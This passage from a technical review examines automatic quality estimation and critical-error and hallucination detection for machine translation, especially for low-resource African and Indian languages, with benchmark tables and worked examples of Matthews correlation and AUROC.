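| Hausa | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Igbo | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Twi | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| isiXhosa | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Average of all test sets | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The encoder alone raised the average from 0.27 to 0.36, and training on several related tasks at once raised it to 0.39. The figure for Twi, which AfroXLM-R doesn't cover, stayed near zero. The figures for isiXhosa were probably low for a different reason, which is that the median human score was 100, so there was little difference between translations for any system to rank. GPT-4 returned no usable score for 26% of the Kikuyu translations.

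In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach. They kept the simplified annotation design but collected more than 63,000 scores for news translations in 13 language pairs, from up to six translation systems per pair. Without references, their best model had an average Spearman correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.47 for AfriCOMET and 0.45 for MetricX-24. For French to Wolof, the correlation was 0.69, up from AfriCOMET's 0.41.

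The exception was Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that was missing from both the encoder's training text and the human-scored training data. SSA-COMET reached only 0.24 on Emakhuwa, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted with five scored examples, reached 0.48 and 0.50. Training on tens of thousands of scores in other languages evidently did not make up for the lack of Emakhuwa data. A large language model may be the better choice for a language that the available encoders don't cover, although it costs far more to run.

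Two details make the SSA-COMET results harder to interpret. First, the annotators sometimes barely agreed. For Zulu, the two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.11, and the team left Zulu out of the test. Second, the team removed translations that had very low human scores but very high chrF scores, which means they closely matched the reference. This probably removed some annotation mistakes. But a translation that is perfect except for a missing "not" would also get a very low human score and a very high chrF score, so the cleaning may have removed some of the most dangerous errors from the test.

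### Metrics for Indian languages

*IndicMT Eval* (2022) provides 7,000 MQM annotations in five Indian languages, and its Indic-COMET metric outperformed general versions of COMET in those languages and in some others. The advantage didn't carry over reliably when *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (2024) tested metrics on Assamese, Punjabi, Kannada and Maithili. On one of its two correlation measures, one version of Indic-COMET averaged 0.28 and another 0.23, while a general COMET metric averaged 0.25.

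Kanojia and colleagues have since combined the scattered data into a benchmark of 126,754 translations, from English into six Indian languages and from Nepali, Sinhala and Estonian into English. CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi, had the highest average Spearman correlation at 0.67, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.62. xCOMET-XL reached 0.50, and the weakest small language model only 0.10. CometKiwi had already been trained on human scores for the three pairs into English, so its result is not zero-shot.

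One of their tests comes close to the problem of a single dangerous word. They picked out 1,149 translations in four language pairs that people had scored low for the pair but corrected very little, and compared them with other translations from the same pair with similar human scores. In all four pairs, the QE systems ranked the lightly corrected translations less accurately on average. The drop was small, about 0.07 in Spearman correlation, but it suggests that low-quality translations are harder to recognise when few words are wrong.

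### Fluent text in the wrong language

A QE system scoring output in a low-resource language can fail to detect that the output is in another language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues found this while building substitute references for WMT 2026. They generated up to 26 translations of each document and kept the one that MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL together ranked highest. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 selected translations were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Correct translations were available, but the fluent Russian or Ukrainian ones scored higher.

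To fix this, the team penalized any translation that a separate language classifier placed in the wrong language, with a larger penalty when the classifier was more confident. This left no wrong-language documents and slightly improved the average MetricX score over the original selection. But the classifier often mistook Indonesian for Malay, so the method also penalized some correct Indonesian translations.

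Alastruey and colleagues measured how much a similar check helped across 144 translation directions by multiplying each QE score by the classifier's confidence that the text was in the requested language. In this table, "High" means a language with at least 50 million parallel sentences. The figures are the best average Spearman correlations without a reference translation.

| Direction | QE alone | With language check |
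|---|---|---|
| High to high | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Low to high | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| High to low | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Low to low | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The check matters most for translation from a well-resourced language into a low-resource one, where wrong-language output is most common. Even with the check, QE remains weaker in that direction. BLASER 3 shows the same imbalance. Its developers left the encoder unchanged during training, to preserve what it had learned about other languages, and added 10 million artificially scored translations. For translation into English, BLASER 3 reached a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for MetricX-24, but for translation out of English it reached 0.46, compared with 0.47 for MetricX-24.

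Having a reference translation doesn't always solve the problem. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) uses SSA-COMET as its main metric but also reports chrF, because COMET can fail to penalize fluent text in the wrong language. Such text shares few character sequences with the reference, so a high COMET score with a low chrF score is a warning sign.

### When the same score means different things

A QE system can rank translations well within each language and still give scores that are useless for comparing languages. Kanojia and colleagues describe the problem with a simple equation. For a translation of true quality *q* in language pair *l*, the automatic score is roughly

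*m* = *a*ₗ + *b*ₗ*q*

The offset *a*ₗ raises or lowers every score in a language pair by the same amount, regardless of translation quality. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so measuring correlation within the pair won't detect the offset.

CometKiwi-XL ranked translations best within language pairs, but its average scores for the six pairs from English into Indian languages had a correlation of only 0.34 with the average human scores. The correlation was 0.91 for xCOMET-XL, which ranked translations less well within pairs. Both figures are very uncertain because they are based on only six pairs, and the human averages may not be fully comparable across pairs. Pooling the translations from all nine pairs gave a firmer result, with CometKiwi-XL's correlation falling from 0.67 to 0.55 and xCOMET-XL's staying at 0.50.

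The offset also changes which translations a cut-off catches. A system that flags scores below *t* flags translations with a quality below (*t* − *a*ₗ) ÷ *b*ₗ. Suppose *t* is 40 and *b*ₗ is 1. With an offset of −20, the system flags everything below a quality of 60, including many acceptable translations. With an offset of 35, it flags only those below 5 and misses most catastrophic ones.

*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) uses a separate quality estimation model and a separate cut-off for each translation direction. Setting a reliable cut-off requires some human-scored translations in that direction, which most low-resource languages still lack.

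## What have the critical error detection tasks shown?

Detectors find errors that software has inserted into good translations much more reliably than errors that translation systems make. On natural errors from 2021, the best detectors had Matthews correlations between 0.32 (Japanese) and 0.55 (German), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On inserted errors, several detectors have scored above 0.9. The WMT tasks covered only German, Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese, each paired with English, so they provide almost no direct evidence about low-resource languages.

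### The 2021 task

In the 2021 task described earlier, translators labeled machine translations of English comments by Wikipedia users. Some of the comments came from a competition on detecting toxic comments. The translators marked individual words and gave each error one of the five categories, but Specia and colleagues reduced these annotations to one label per sentence. For each language, teams had about 7,000 to 8,000 labeled sentences for training and 1,000 for development. They had to predict the labels of another 1,000 using only the source and the translation.

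| English into | Critical in training data | Baseline (Matthews) | Best system (Matthews) | Best system (F1 on errors) | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28% | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Czech | 17% | 0.388 | 0.511 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 16% | 0.187 | 0.353 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 9% | 0.214 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The last column assumes that critical errors were as common in the test data as in the training data. The F1 scores differ from those in the published description, which gives an F1 of around 0.9 for detecting errors in every language. The organisers seem to have swapped the columns for errors and acceptable sentences. If the best system for Japanese had scored an F1 of 0.94 on critical errors, its Matthews correlation would have been above 0.9, but it was 0.318.

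### What a Matthews correlation of 0.3 means

The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four possible outcomes. If *TP* is the number of critical sentences flagged, *FN* the number missed, *FP* the number of acceptable sentences flagged and *TN* the number left alone, then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is Pearson's correlation applied to two columns of ones and zeros. A detector that flags everything gets 0 by convention, however common errors are.

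Suppose 90 of 1,000 sentences contain a critical error, and a detector flags 100 sentences and is right about 35 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Acceptable | 65 | 845 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

MCC = (35 × 845 − 65 × 55) ÷ √(100 × 90 × 910 × 900) = 26,000 ÷ 85,854 ≈ 0.30

The detector in the example misses 61% of the critical errors, and 65% of its alarms are false. The best real result for Japanese is very close to this. That system's F1 scores imply that it correctly flagged about 35 sentences and misclassified about 114, while the example detector misclassifies 120.

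A detector like this is still somewhat useful to a reviewer with limited time. About one in three flagged sentences has a critical error, compared with one in eleven (9%) overall. But 6% of unflagged sentences also have one, so a reviewer can't assume they are safe.

The coefficient also depends on the base rate, the share of sentences with critical errors. A detector that catches 64% of critical sentences and wrongly flags 11% of the others would roughly match the German winner's scores. Its coefficient would be 0.54 if 28% of sentences were critical and 0.42 if 9% were. The base rate could therefore explain about half of the gap between German and Japanese. It can't explain why scores were so much higher for Czech than for Chinese, since critical errors were about equally common in the two.

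### What the leading systems added

The baseline used the TransQuest design described earlier, with a small version of the XLM-R encoder. The leading teams used a version with twice as many parameters, and most combined the predictions of several models.

The Huawei team also had Google and Baidu translate each source sentence and gave these translations to the classifier as extra input. Its system had the highest scores in Chinese and Japanese. The team from NICT, a Japanese research institute, first trained XLM-R to predict six automatic quality measures on 70 million sentence pairs, then used the official data. It came first in German and Czech, but last of the six teams in Japanese. German was the only language in which the winner was significantly better than every other team.

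The Imperial College London team (Jiang, Li and Specia, 2021, *ICL's Submission to the WMT21 Critical Error Detection Shared Task*) tried to give the classifier direct hints about the five categories by using existing tools to label toxic sentences, positive or negative sentiment, and names, dates and numbers. In one Chinese translation, the system had turned the word "beavers" into a name. The classifier correctly flagged the error, apparently because the name-labelling tool found a name in the Chinese but not in the English. In another, the tool recognised Cologne as a place in the Chinese but not in the English, so the classifier flagged a correct translation.

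The gains from these hints were small and unstable. When Jiang and colleagues marked the names of religious and similar groups in the Japanese data, the best of three training runs scored 0.247, but the average was 0.193, below the 0.224 without the hint.

Both kinds of help would be harder to get in a low-resource language. Of the five languages, the toxicity tool supported only English and German. The tools for sentiment and names didn't support Czech either, so the team had to leave out most of its hints. A second translation is also a weaker check if every available system translates the language badly.

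### What the 2021 labels leave out

The organisers removed translations with too many errors to annotate, so the detectors had no examples of these failures in training, and the scores don't show whether the detectors would flag them. A translation that repeats one phrase ten times may well be easier to catch than a wrong date, but a fluent translation unrelated to the source may not be.

The labels also make detectors look somewhat worse than they are. If only one of the three translators noticed an error, the sentence counts as acceptable, and a detector that flags it loses points. A detector also loses points for flagging critical errors outside the five categories. Without figures for how often the translators agreed, it is hard to know how high a perfect detector could have scored.

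The test sets were also small. The Japanese set had about 90 critical sentences, so a measured recall of 39% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

### Planted errors at WMT 2022

In 2022 the organisers replaced natural errors with artificial ones. Zerva and colleagues took English–German and Portuguese–English news translations and used a program called SMAUG to put errors in some of them by adding or deleting content, swapping names, changing numbers or reversing the meaning. People checked the results in the test sets, which had 500 sentences each. Toxicity and safety were no longer separate categories, and the German data had no reversed meanings because SMAUG could create those only in English.

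Teams could train on SMAUG's errors or only on ordinary quality judgements such as direct assessment (DA) scores. The table shows Matthews correlations.

| System | Trained on planted errors? | English to German | Portuguese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU X Upstage | Yes | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| Baseline (XLM-R) | Yes | 0.855 | 0.934 |
| aiXplain | Partly | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| IST-Unbabel | No | 0.564 | 0.721 |
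| Baseline (COMET-QE) | No | 0.074 | −0.001 |

The aiXplain system trained decision trees on planted errors, but the trees used scores and language features not designed for such errors.

Zerva and colleagues attribute the very high scores to the regular patterns in SMAUG's errors, which a model can learn from enough examples. They consider it much more realistic to train without planted errors, because labeled examples of real critical errors are scarce.

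COMET-QE had been among the best metrics of its kind a year earlier, yet in Portuguese it found 14% of the critical errors, the same share as picking sentences at random would find. IST-Unbabel's entry, which was also trained only on human quality scores, found 76%. A general QE system can therefore detect small, dangerous errors, but being good at judging overall quality doesn't guarantee that it will.

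Even the realistic setting was easier than real use, because teams didn't have to decide how low a score must be to flag a translation. The organisers counted the true errors in the test set and flagged that many of each system's most suspicious translations. A hospital screening its translations wouldn't know in advance how many errors they contain. The recall figures imply 63 errors in German and 71 in Portuguese, or 13% and 14% of sentences, although the organisers describe the data as containing about 5%.

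WMT added Marathi and Yoruba to its other QE tasks that year but not to this one. Only three teams took part, and the organisers proposed adding critical errors to the main QE task as a test of robustness. In 2023 WMT introduced a task in which systems mark error spans and rate their severity. Spans help someone correcting a translation more than a yes-or-no label does. The 2025 evaluation again included span annotation, and Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues (2025) used GPT models for it in *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task*.

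### SynCED-EnDe

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), at the University of Bonn, have since returned to the yes-or-no version of the task in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*. They collected English sentences published on Stack Exchange forums and the British government's website between August 2024 and August 2025, and translated them into German with DeepL. They then used GPT-4o to insert one error into half of the translations, either by changing a name, a number, a negation or a safety instruction, or by adding an insult.

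The dataset has 1,000 "gold" pairs for testing and 8,000 "silver" pairs for training. Language models checked the gold pairs three times before people verified them, while only language models checked the silver pairs. In both parts, the errors are split evenly among the five types.

The large XLM-R encoder, trained and tested on this data, had a Matthews correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.46 on the 2021 German data. Chopra and colleagues attribute the improvement to the equal numbers of good and bad translations and to cleaner labels. But equal numbers alone do little to raise the coefficient. The detector in the earlier example, which catches 64% of errors and wrongly flags 11% of other sentences, scores 0.54 at the 2021 error rate and 0.55 when half of the sentences are bad.

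The gap is even larger for models trained on neither dataset, so balanced training data may help a model learn but can't fully explain the gap. Without any examples, GPT-4o scores 0.33 on the 2021 data and 0.95 on SynCED-EnDe. The errors in SynCED-EnDe must therefore be easier to recognise, or its labels much more consistent, and probably both. GPT-4o created those errors, but this doesn't seem to give it an advantage, because Llama 3.3, a model from another company, scores 0.96.

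The creators acknowledge that GPT-4o's errors may differ from those translation systems make. A natural mistake often has a cause that may also mislead the detector, such as an ambiguous word or unfamiliar slang, while an error planted in an otherwise good translation has no such cause.

### Language models of different sizes

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) compares encoders and language models on the English–German data from all three sources. It uses the development sentences, so its scores on the 2021 data aren't strictly comparable with those of the original competition. The table shows some of the Matthews correlations.

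| Model | How it was used | WMT 2021 (natural errors) | WMT 2022 (planted) | SynCED-EnDe (planted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | Trained | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | Short instruction | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | Same, with eight examples | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | Detailed instructions | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | Majority vote of three answers | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
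| GPT-4o-mini | Short instruction | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Short instruction | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the 2021 data with a short instruction to look for any major error, and 0.41 with a detailed one that listed the five WMT categories and told the model to accept a sentence when in doubt. Part of its apparent weakness therefore came from looking for a wider range of errors than the labels covered.

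Its F1 scores on the 2022 data similarly imply that, with the short instruction, it caught more than 90% of the planted errors but also flagged about one in ten of the other translations. Some of those flagged translations may contain real mistakes, because they came from the development set and people had checked only the test set.

Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 171,500 sentence pairs, 91% of them from the 2022 data. Its score rose by 0.49 on the 2022 errors and by 0.21 on the natural errors of 2021, so training on mostly artificial errors seems to help with natural errors, but much less than with artificial ones. They summarise the fine-tuned model's correlations as 0.92 to 0.94, which leaves out the 0.51 on the 2021 errors, the only natural ones in the study.

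That 0.51 is no better than the 0.546 that the 2021 winner, a much smaller model, scored. Either natural errors are still hard to detect or inconsistent labels prevent anyone from scoring much higher. Researchers could find out which by checking how well one translator's labels predict the majority of the others. It would also help to test newer models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and its scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. SynCED-EnDe would be of little use for testing those models because GPT-4o already gets nearly everything in it right.

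### Models small enough for a laptop

Detectors that run offline would suit confidential documents and places with poor internet connections. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) ran models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on a laptop and tested them on the same three English–German datasets.

| Model | How it was used | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
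| LFM2, 350 million | Instruction only | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Instruction only | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Twelve examples | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | Instruction only | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | Twelve examples | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

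Chopra and colleagues describe the smallest model as usable with only an instruction, but its scores are no better than guessing. The two larger models improved considerably after fine-tuning, though they still scored below 0.4 on natural errors. Of these two, Qwen was more accurate on planted errors but took nearly ten times as long per sentence.

The two smallest models mostly missed wrong numbers and names. Gemma handled those better but had trouble with subtle changes of sentiment and reworded safety advice. A small detector can therefore miss a changed dose, one of the errors a clinic would most want to catch.

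Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Fine-tuned Gemma's two F1 scores on SynCED-EnDe would together require almost 900 correctly flagged errors, but the test set contains only 500. Fine-tuned Qwen's F1 scores on the 2022 data are impossible for a similar reason. The general pattern is plausible, but the individual scores need checking.

### From a balanced test set to real traffic

In SynCED-EnDe, half of the translations contain critical errors. A detector that caught 97.5% of these and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the other translations would have a Matthews correlation of 0.95, the same as GPT-4o's. The table shows how that detector would do on 10,000 translations at different error rates.

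| Share with a critical error | Errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,875 | 125 | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| 2% | 200 | 195 | 245 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 250 | 4% | 0.19 |

If one in every thousand translations contains an error, a reviewer would have to read about 26 flagged translations to find one real error. That may be acceptable for medicine leaflets, where a missed error could injure someone, but not for a website that translates millions of comments a day.

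The table's figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If recall fell to the 64% estimated for the best German system of 2021, the detector would miss 72 of the 200 errors in the middle row instead of 5.

Balanced test sets are still useful because they contain enough errors of each type to show whether a model misses, say, wrong numbers. At a 2% base rate, a natural sample would need 5,000 sentences to include 100 errors across all types. To predict the workload, a developer also needs the false alarm rate on ordinary translations and an estimate of the base rate.

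Planted errors can also serve as training data for a detector that researchers then test on natural errors. Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Perspectives on Black-Box Critical Error Detection for Machine Translation*, argue that a yes-or-no label is easier to act on than a quality score. According to the project's code, the Alan Turing Institute's *Critical Error Detection for Machine Translation*, they trained some versions of CometKiwi on planted errors and then on the 2021 data. They compared these with versions trained only on the 2021 data, a cut-off on CometKiwi's ordinary scores, and three language model prompts, one based on the WMT annotators' instructions. Unlike a test on more planted errors, this design can show whether training on planted errors helps a detector find natural ones.

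### Critical error data for low-resource languages

The WMT critical error tasks and the Bonn studies include no low-resource language. Some datasets built for other purposes partly cover this gap. HalOmi includes low-resource languages and labels hallucinations and omissions, but it doesn't label wrong numbers or reversed negations separately. Kanojia and colleagues picked out translations that scored low but had been only lightly corrected. These probably include some critical errors, but nobody labeled them for possible harm.

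The SynCED-EnDe method would be difficult to copy in the languages that need it most. It requires translations good enough to count as correct and a language model that can change one detail without damaging the rest. For Yoruba or Sinhala, the best models may now be able to produce the translations and make the changes, with a native speaker checking the results. For Maasai, many of the translations assumed to be correct might be wrong before any errors are inserted.

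Labeling natural output as in 2021, but keeping sentences with too many errors as a separate class, would avoid this problem. It would also show how often a system fails completely and how often it makes a single dangerous mistake, and detectors could be scored separately on each. Single-word errors would take longer to collect where systems often mistranslate whole sentences, because annotators can find them only in translations that are otherwise intelligible.

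## Which methods detect invented, missing or toxic content?

The most dependable signs of a hallucination in a low-resource language are a low confidence score from the translation model itself and a low score from a similarity tool that covers the language. Tools trained on only a few languages may do no better than chance. Omissions need a different check, because every word in an incomplete translation can be correct. Word lists can find added insults in about 200 languages, but in some languages they raise many false alarms, and it is unclear how much they miss.

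### Signals from inside the translation model

A translation model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a measure of its confidence costs nothing extra. The usual measure is the average log-probability. For a source *x* and a translation with *L* tokens, where *h*ₜ stands for the tokens before token *t*, it is

score = (1 ÷ *L*) × Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *h*ₜ)

In the invented goat example, a well-trained model might write "The goat is sick" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms are −0.51, −0.22, −0.11 and −0.11, which average −0.24. The poorly trained model writes "The film is good" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.04, 0.9 and 0.2, whose logarithms average −1.36. A cut-off of −1 would flag only the film sentence.

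Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring badly just because they are long, but it also dilutes the effect of a single wrong word. If a model gives 19 words a probability of 0.8 each and one wrong word 0.04, the average log-probability is −0.37, far from the cut-off. In very short texts, a single word can dominate the score. In one test from English to Spanish, the name "Kemet", correctly left unchanged, scored −2.76, while the comment "Oh", mistranslated as "Why don't you do it?", scored −2.18 and so looked safer.

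Source contribution, which ALTI+ calculates for each output word, measures detachment more directly. Detectors use its average over the whole translation.

Another internal signal is attention. At each step, the network assigns weights to the source tokens, adding up to 1, that control how much information it takes from each. Averaging these weights over all steps shows which parts of the source the network used. Optimal transport measures how much weight would have to move to turn this pattern into a normal one. If *a*ᵢ is the average weight on source token *i*, and the normal pattern is an even spread over *n* tokens, then

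distance = ½ × Σ |*a*ᵢ − 1/*n*|

For a source of five tokens, weights of 0.15, 0.25, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15 give a distance of 0.10. If one token, perhaps the final full stop, has a weight of 0.92 and the other four have 0.02 each, the distance is 0.72.

An even spread is a crude model of normal attention, so Guerreiro and colleagues also compared each translation's attention with that of good translations of similar length. Their combined detector uses the comparison with an even spread to catch extreme cases and the one with good translations for everything else.

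### Comparing the source with the output

External methods need only the source text and its translation. LaBSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. LaBSE was trained to pick out a sentence's true translation from among wrong ones, which is close to the task of spotting a hallucination. BLASER 2.0 uses vectors from SONAR, an encoder that covers 200 languages, and learns from human judgements to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning.

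Cross-lingual inference is the task of judging whether a sentence in one language follows from a sentence in another. The XNLI detector, named after the 15-language dataset it was trained on, multiplies the probability that the source implies the translation by the probability that the translation implies the source. If "The clinic opens at eight and closes at five" is translated as "The clinic opens at eight", the source implies the translation (say 0.98), but the translation doesn't imply the source (say 0.05), so the score is only about 0.05.

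### Repetition, length and copying

Surface checks need the least computation, and some are very precise. One common rule flags a translation if its most frequent four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested it on German-to-English translations that an automatic quality score also placed among the worst 1%. All 32 translations it flagged were repetitive hallucinations, but it missed the other 54, many of which were probably mild, like "unmistakable in design and design". A rule that flags identical translations of several different sources did much worse. Of the 47 translations it flagged, 18 were correct and only 10 were hallucinations.

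The optimal transport detector improved when it compared translations only with others of similar length, especially at finding repetition. A simple string comparison can catch source text that a system has copied instead of translating. Attention-based detectors and LaBSE can miss these copies, because the attention pattern for a copy looks normal and two identical texts get a perfect LaBSE score.

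### The area under the ROC curve

Most studies compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the share of acceptable translations wrongly flagged, at every cut-off. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random acceptable translation. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it is useful for comparing languages but can make a detector look more practical than it is. In the German–English data, LaBSE had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the cut-off where it caught 90% of hallucinations, it also flagged 27% of the other translations. Many of these other translations had been chosen because they looked suspicious, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary text should be lower. But in most well-resourced languages, even a 2% rate would produce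 far more false alarms than there are hallucinations.

### What the German–English studies found

Three studies from 2022 used the same German–English data and shaped much of the later work. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a conventional model and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences that weren't in its training data. Professional translators then checked 3,415 of the translations, mostly ones that ten detectors had ranked as suspicious. Even so, 60% were correct and only 294 were hallucinations.

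Average log-probability was the best detector that didn't need a reference, beating several methods designed to detect hallucinations. COMET-QE missed almost all fully detached hallucinations.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) then tried source contribution, LaBSE and XNLI in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of fully detached hallucinations, 67% of the translations flagged by source contribution were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. LaBSE and XNLI were about as good as source contribution at detecting fully detached hallucinations, and better at detecting hallucinations overall.

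The optimal transport study reported results separately for each type. "Strongly detached" translations keep some link to the source. For example, a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in central Stockholm. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
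| Source contribution | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Optimal transport | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| LaBSE | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| CometKiwi (trained QE) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Almost all methods detect translations that are completely unrelated to the source. Those that mix correct and invented content are harder to detect, and only LaBSE does well on them.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested the detectors on the Nepali and Romanian data described earlier. Log-probability scored 0.92 for Romanian, where the hallucinations were mostly detached, but 0.26 for Nepali, where they were mostly repetitive. A score that far below 0.5 means it ranked most hallucinations as safer than other translations. This is probably because the model finds a phrase more likely once it has repeated it, so a loop raises the translation's average log-probability. For Nepali, optimal transport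 scored 0.90 and LaBSE 0.92. The Nepali sample is small, but the result is a good reason to run a repetition check alongside log-probability.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag only triggers another attempt at translation. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, the researchers took 200 translations that log-probability had flagged and generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network. COMET-QE then picked the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by about two thirds.

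### HalOmi: the same detectors in 18 directions

Dale and colleagues built HalOmi in 2023 to test whether such results hold beyond German. It pairs English with five well-resourced languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), in both directions. It also includes the Spanish-Yoruba pair, for which the translation model had no direct training data. The model was the smallest in Meta's NLLB-200 family, with 600 million parameters.

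The source texts were FLORES sentences and, for most directions, noisier comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The team chose some translations at random and others because existing detectors ranked them as suspicious. For each language, one professional translator marked the invented words in the output and the omitted words in the source, and another reviewed the marks. Both had first scored at least 96% on a qualifying test.

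The translators counted a wrong word as a mistranslation rather than a hallucination if they could find any plausible connection between it and a source word. Errors of one or two words were "word-level", larger ones "partial", and those affecting all but one or two words "full". The team discarded translations that were garbled or in the wrong language, which left 144 to 197 per direction.

Because hallucinations have several levels of severity, HalOmi uses a variant of AUROC, the share of pairs of translations with different labels that a detector puts in the right order. For example, one full hallucination, one partial hallucination and two translations with none form five such pairs. A detector that orders four of them correctly scores 0.80.

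The best hallucination score was 0.89 in high-resource directions and 0.79 in low-resource ones. Among the older methods, log-probability was the most consistent across directions. The table shows average scores for ranking translations by the severity of their worst hallucination or omission.

| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Source contribution | 0.62 | 0.67 |
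| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| BLASER 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

XNLI went from one of the best detectors to little better than guessing, while the performance of the internal methods barely changed between the two groups. External tools must be able to process both languages, and most had been trained on too little Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba to do that. Internal methods avoid this problem because they only use numbers from the model that produced the translation.

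However, some external tools fail less than others, most clearly BLASER. Its encoder covers far more languages than most, and it was trained on human similarity judgements to rank translations by how much meaning they preserve. But broad coverage doesn't guarantee good results for every language pair, and even BLASER scored only 0.61 from Yoruba to Spanish. LaBSE scored 0.82 from English to Yoruba but 0.58 from English to Manipuri, so a developer needs to know how well a tool handles the particular language.

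The optimal transport detector, which had done well on German, averaged 0.53 on hallucinations. It looks for unusual attention patterns, but in the NLLB model about 75% of the attention goes to the end-of-sentence marker whether or not the translation is good, so an unusual pattern is weak evidence of a hallucination. Removing the marker hardly improved detection.

HalOmi may overstate how well log-probability detects hallucinations. The team didn't allow the model to repeat any sequence of four tokens, which prevents most of the loops that log-probability missed in Nepali. The test is also small. The translation direction with the fewest hallucinations has about five, or 3% of fewer than 200 translations. The averages across directions are therefore more reliable than the scores for single directions, but all the scores come from one model.

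Dale and colleagues also looked for individual invented words. One of their measures is the difference between a word's log-probability given the source and its log-probability given an empty source. This difference is the logarithm of *s*ₜ, the source correction in the earlier explanation of why translations detach. In high-resource languages, it detected invented words better than ordinary log-probability did. Source contribution did better still, and combining the signals worked best.

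### The Sinhala–English detector of October 2026

HalOmi doesn't cover Sinhala, so Obeysekara and Jayatilleke made their own data. They took 7,500 Sinhala sentences with English translations and damaged the English in five ways: replacing a name, changing a number, substituting an antonym, swapping subject and object, or having an NLLB model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness. This gave 45,000 examples, and they used a balanced set of 15,000 of them.

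One detector is a multilingual encoder, mDeBERTa, trained to mark the wrong words in a translation. It reached an F1 of 0.84 on individual tokens, compared with 0.79 for XLM-R. Swapped subjects and objects were hardest to detect, since every word still had a counterpart in the Sinhala. On whole sentences, the detector's AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for both LaBSE and log-probability. Adding log-probability to the detector did not improve it.

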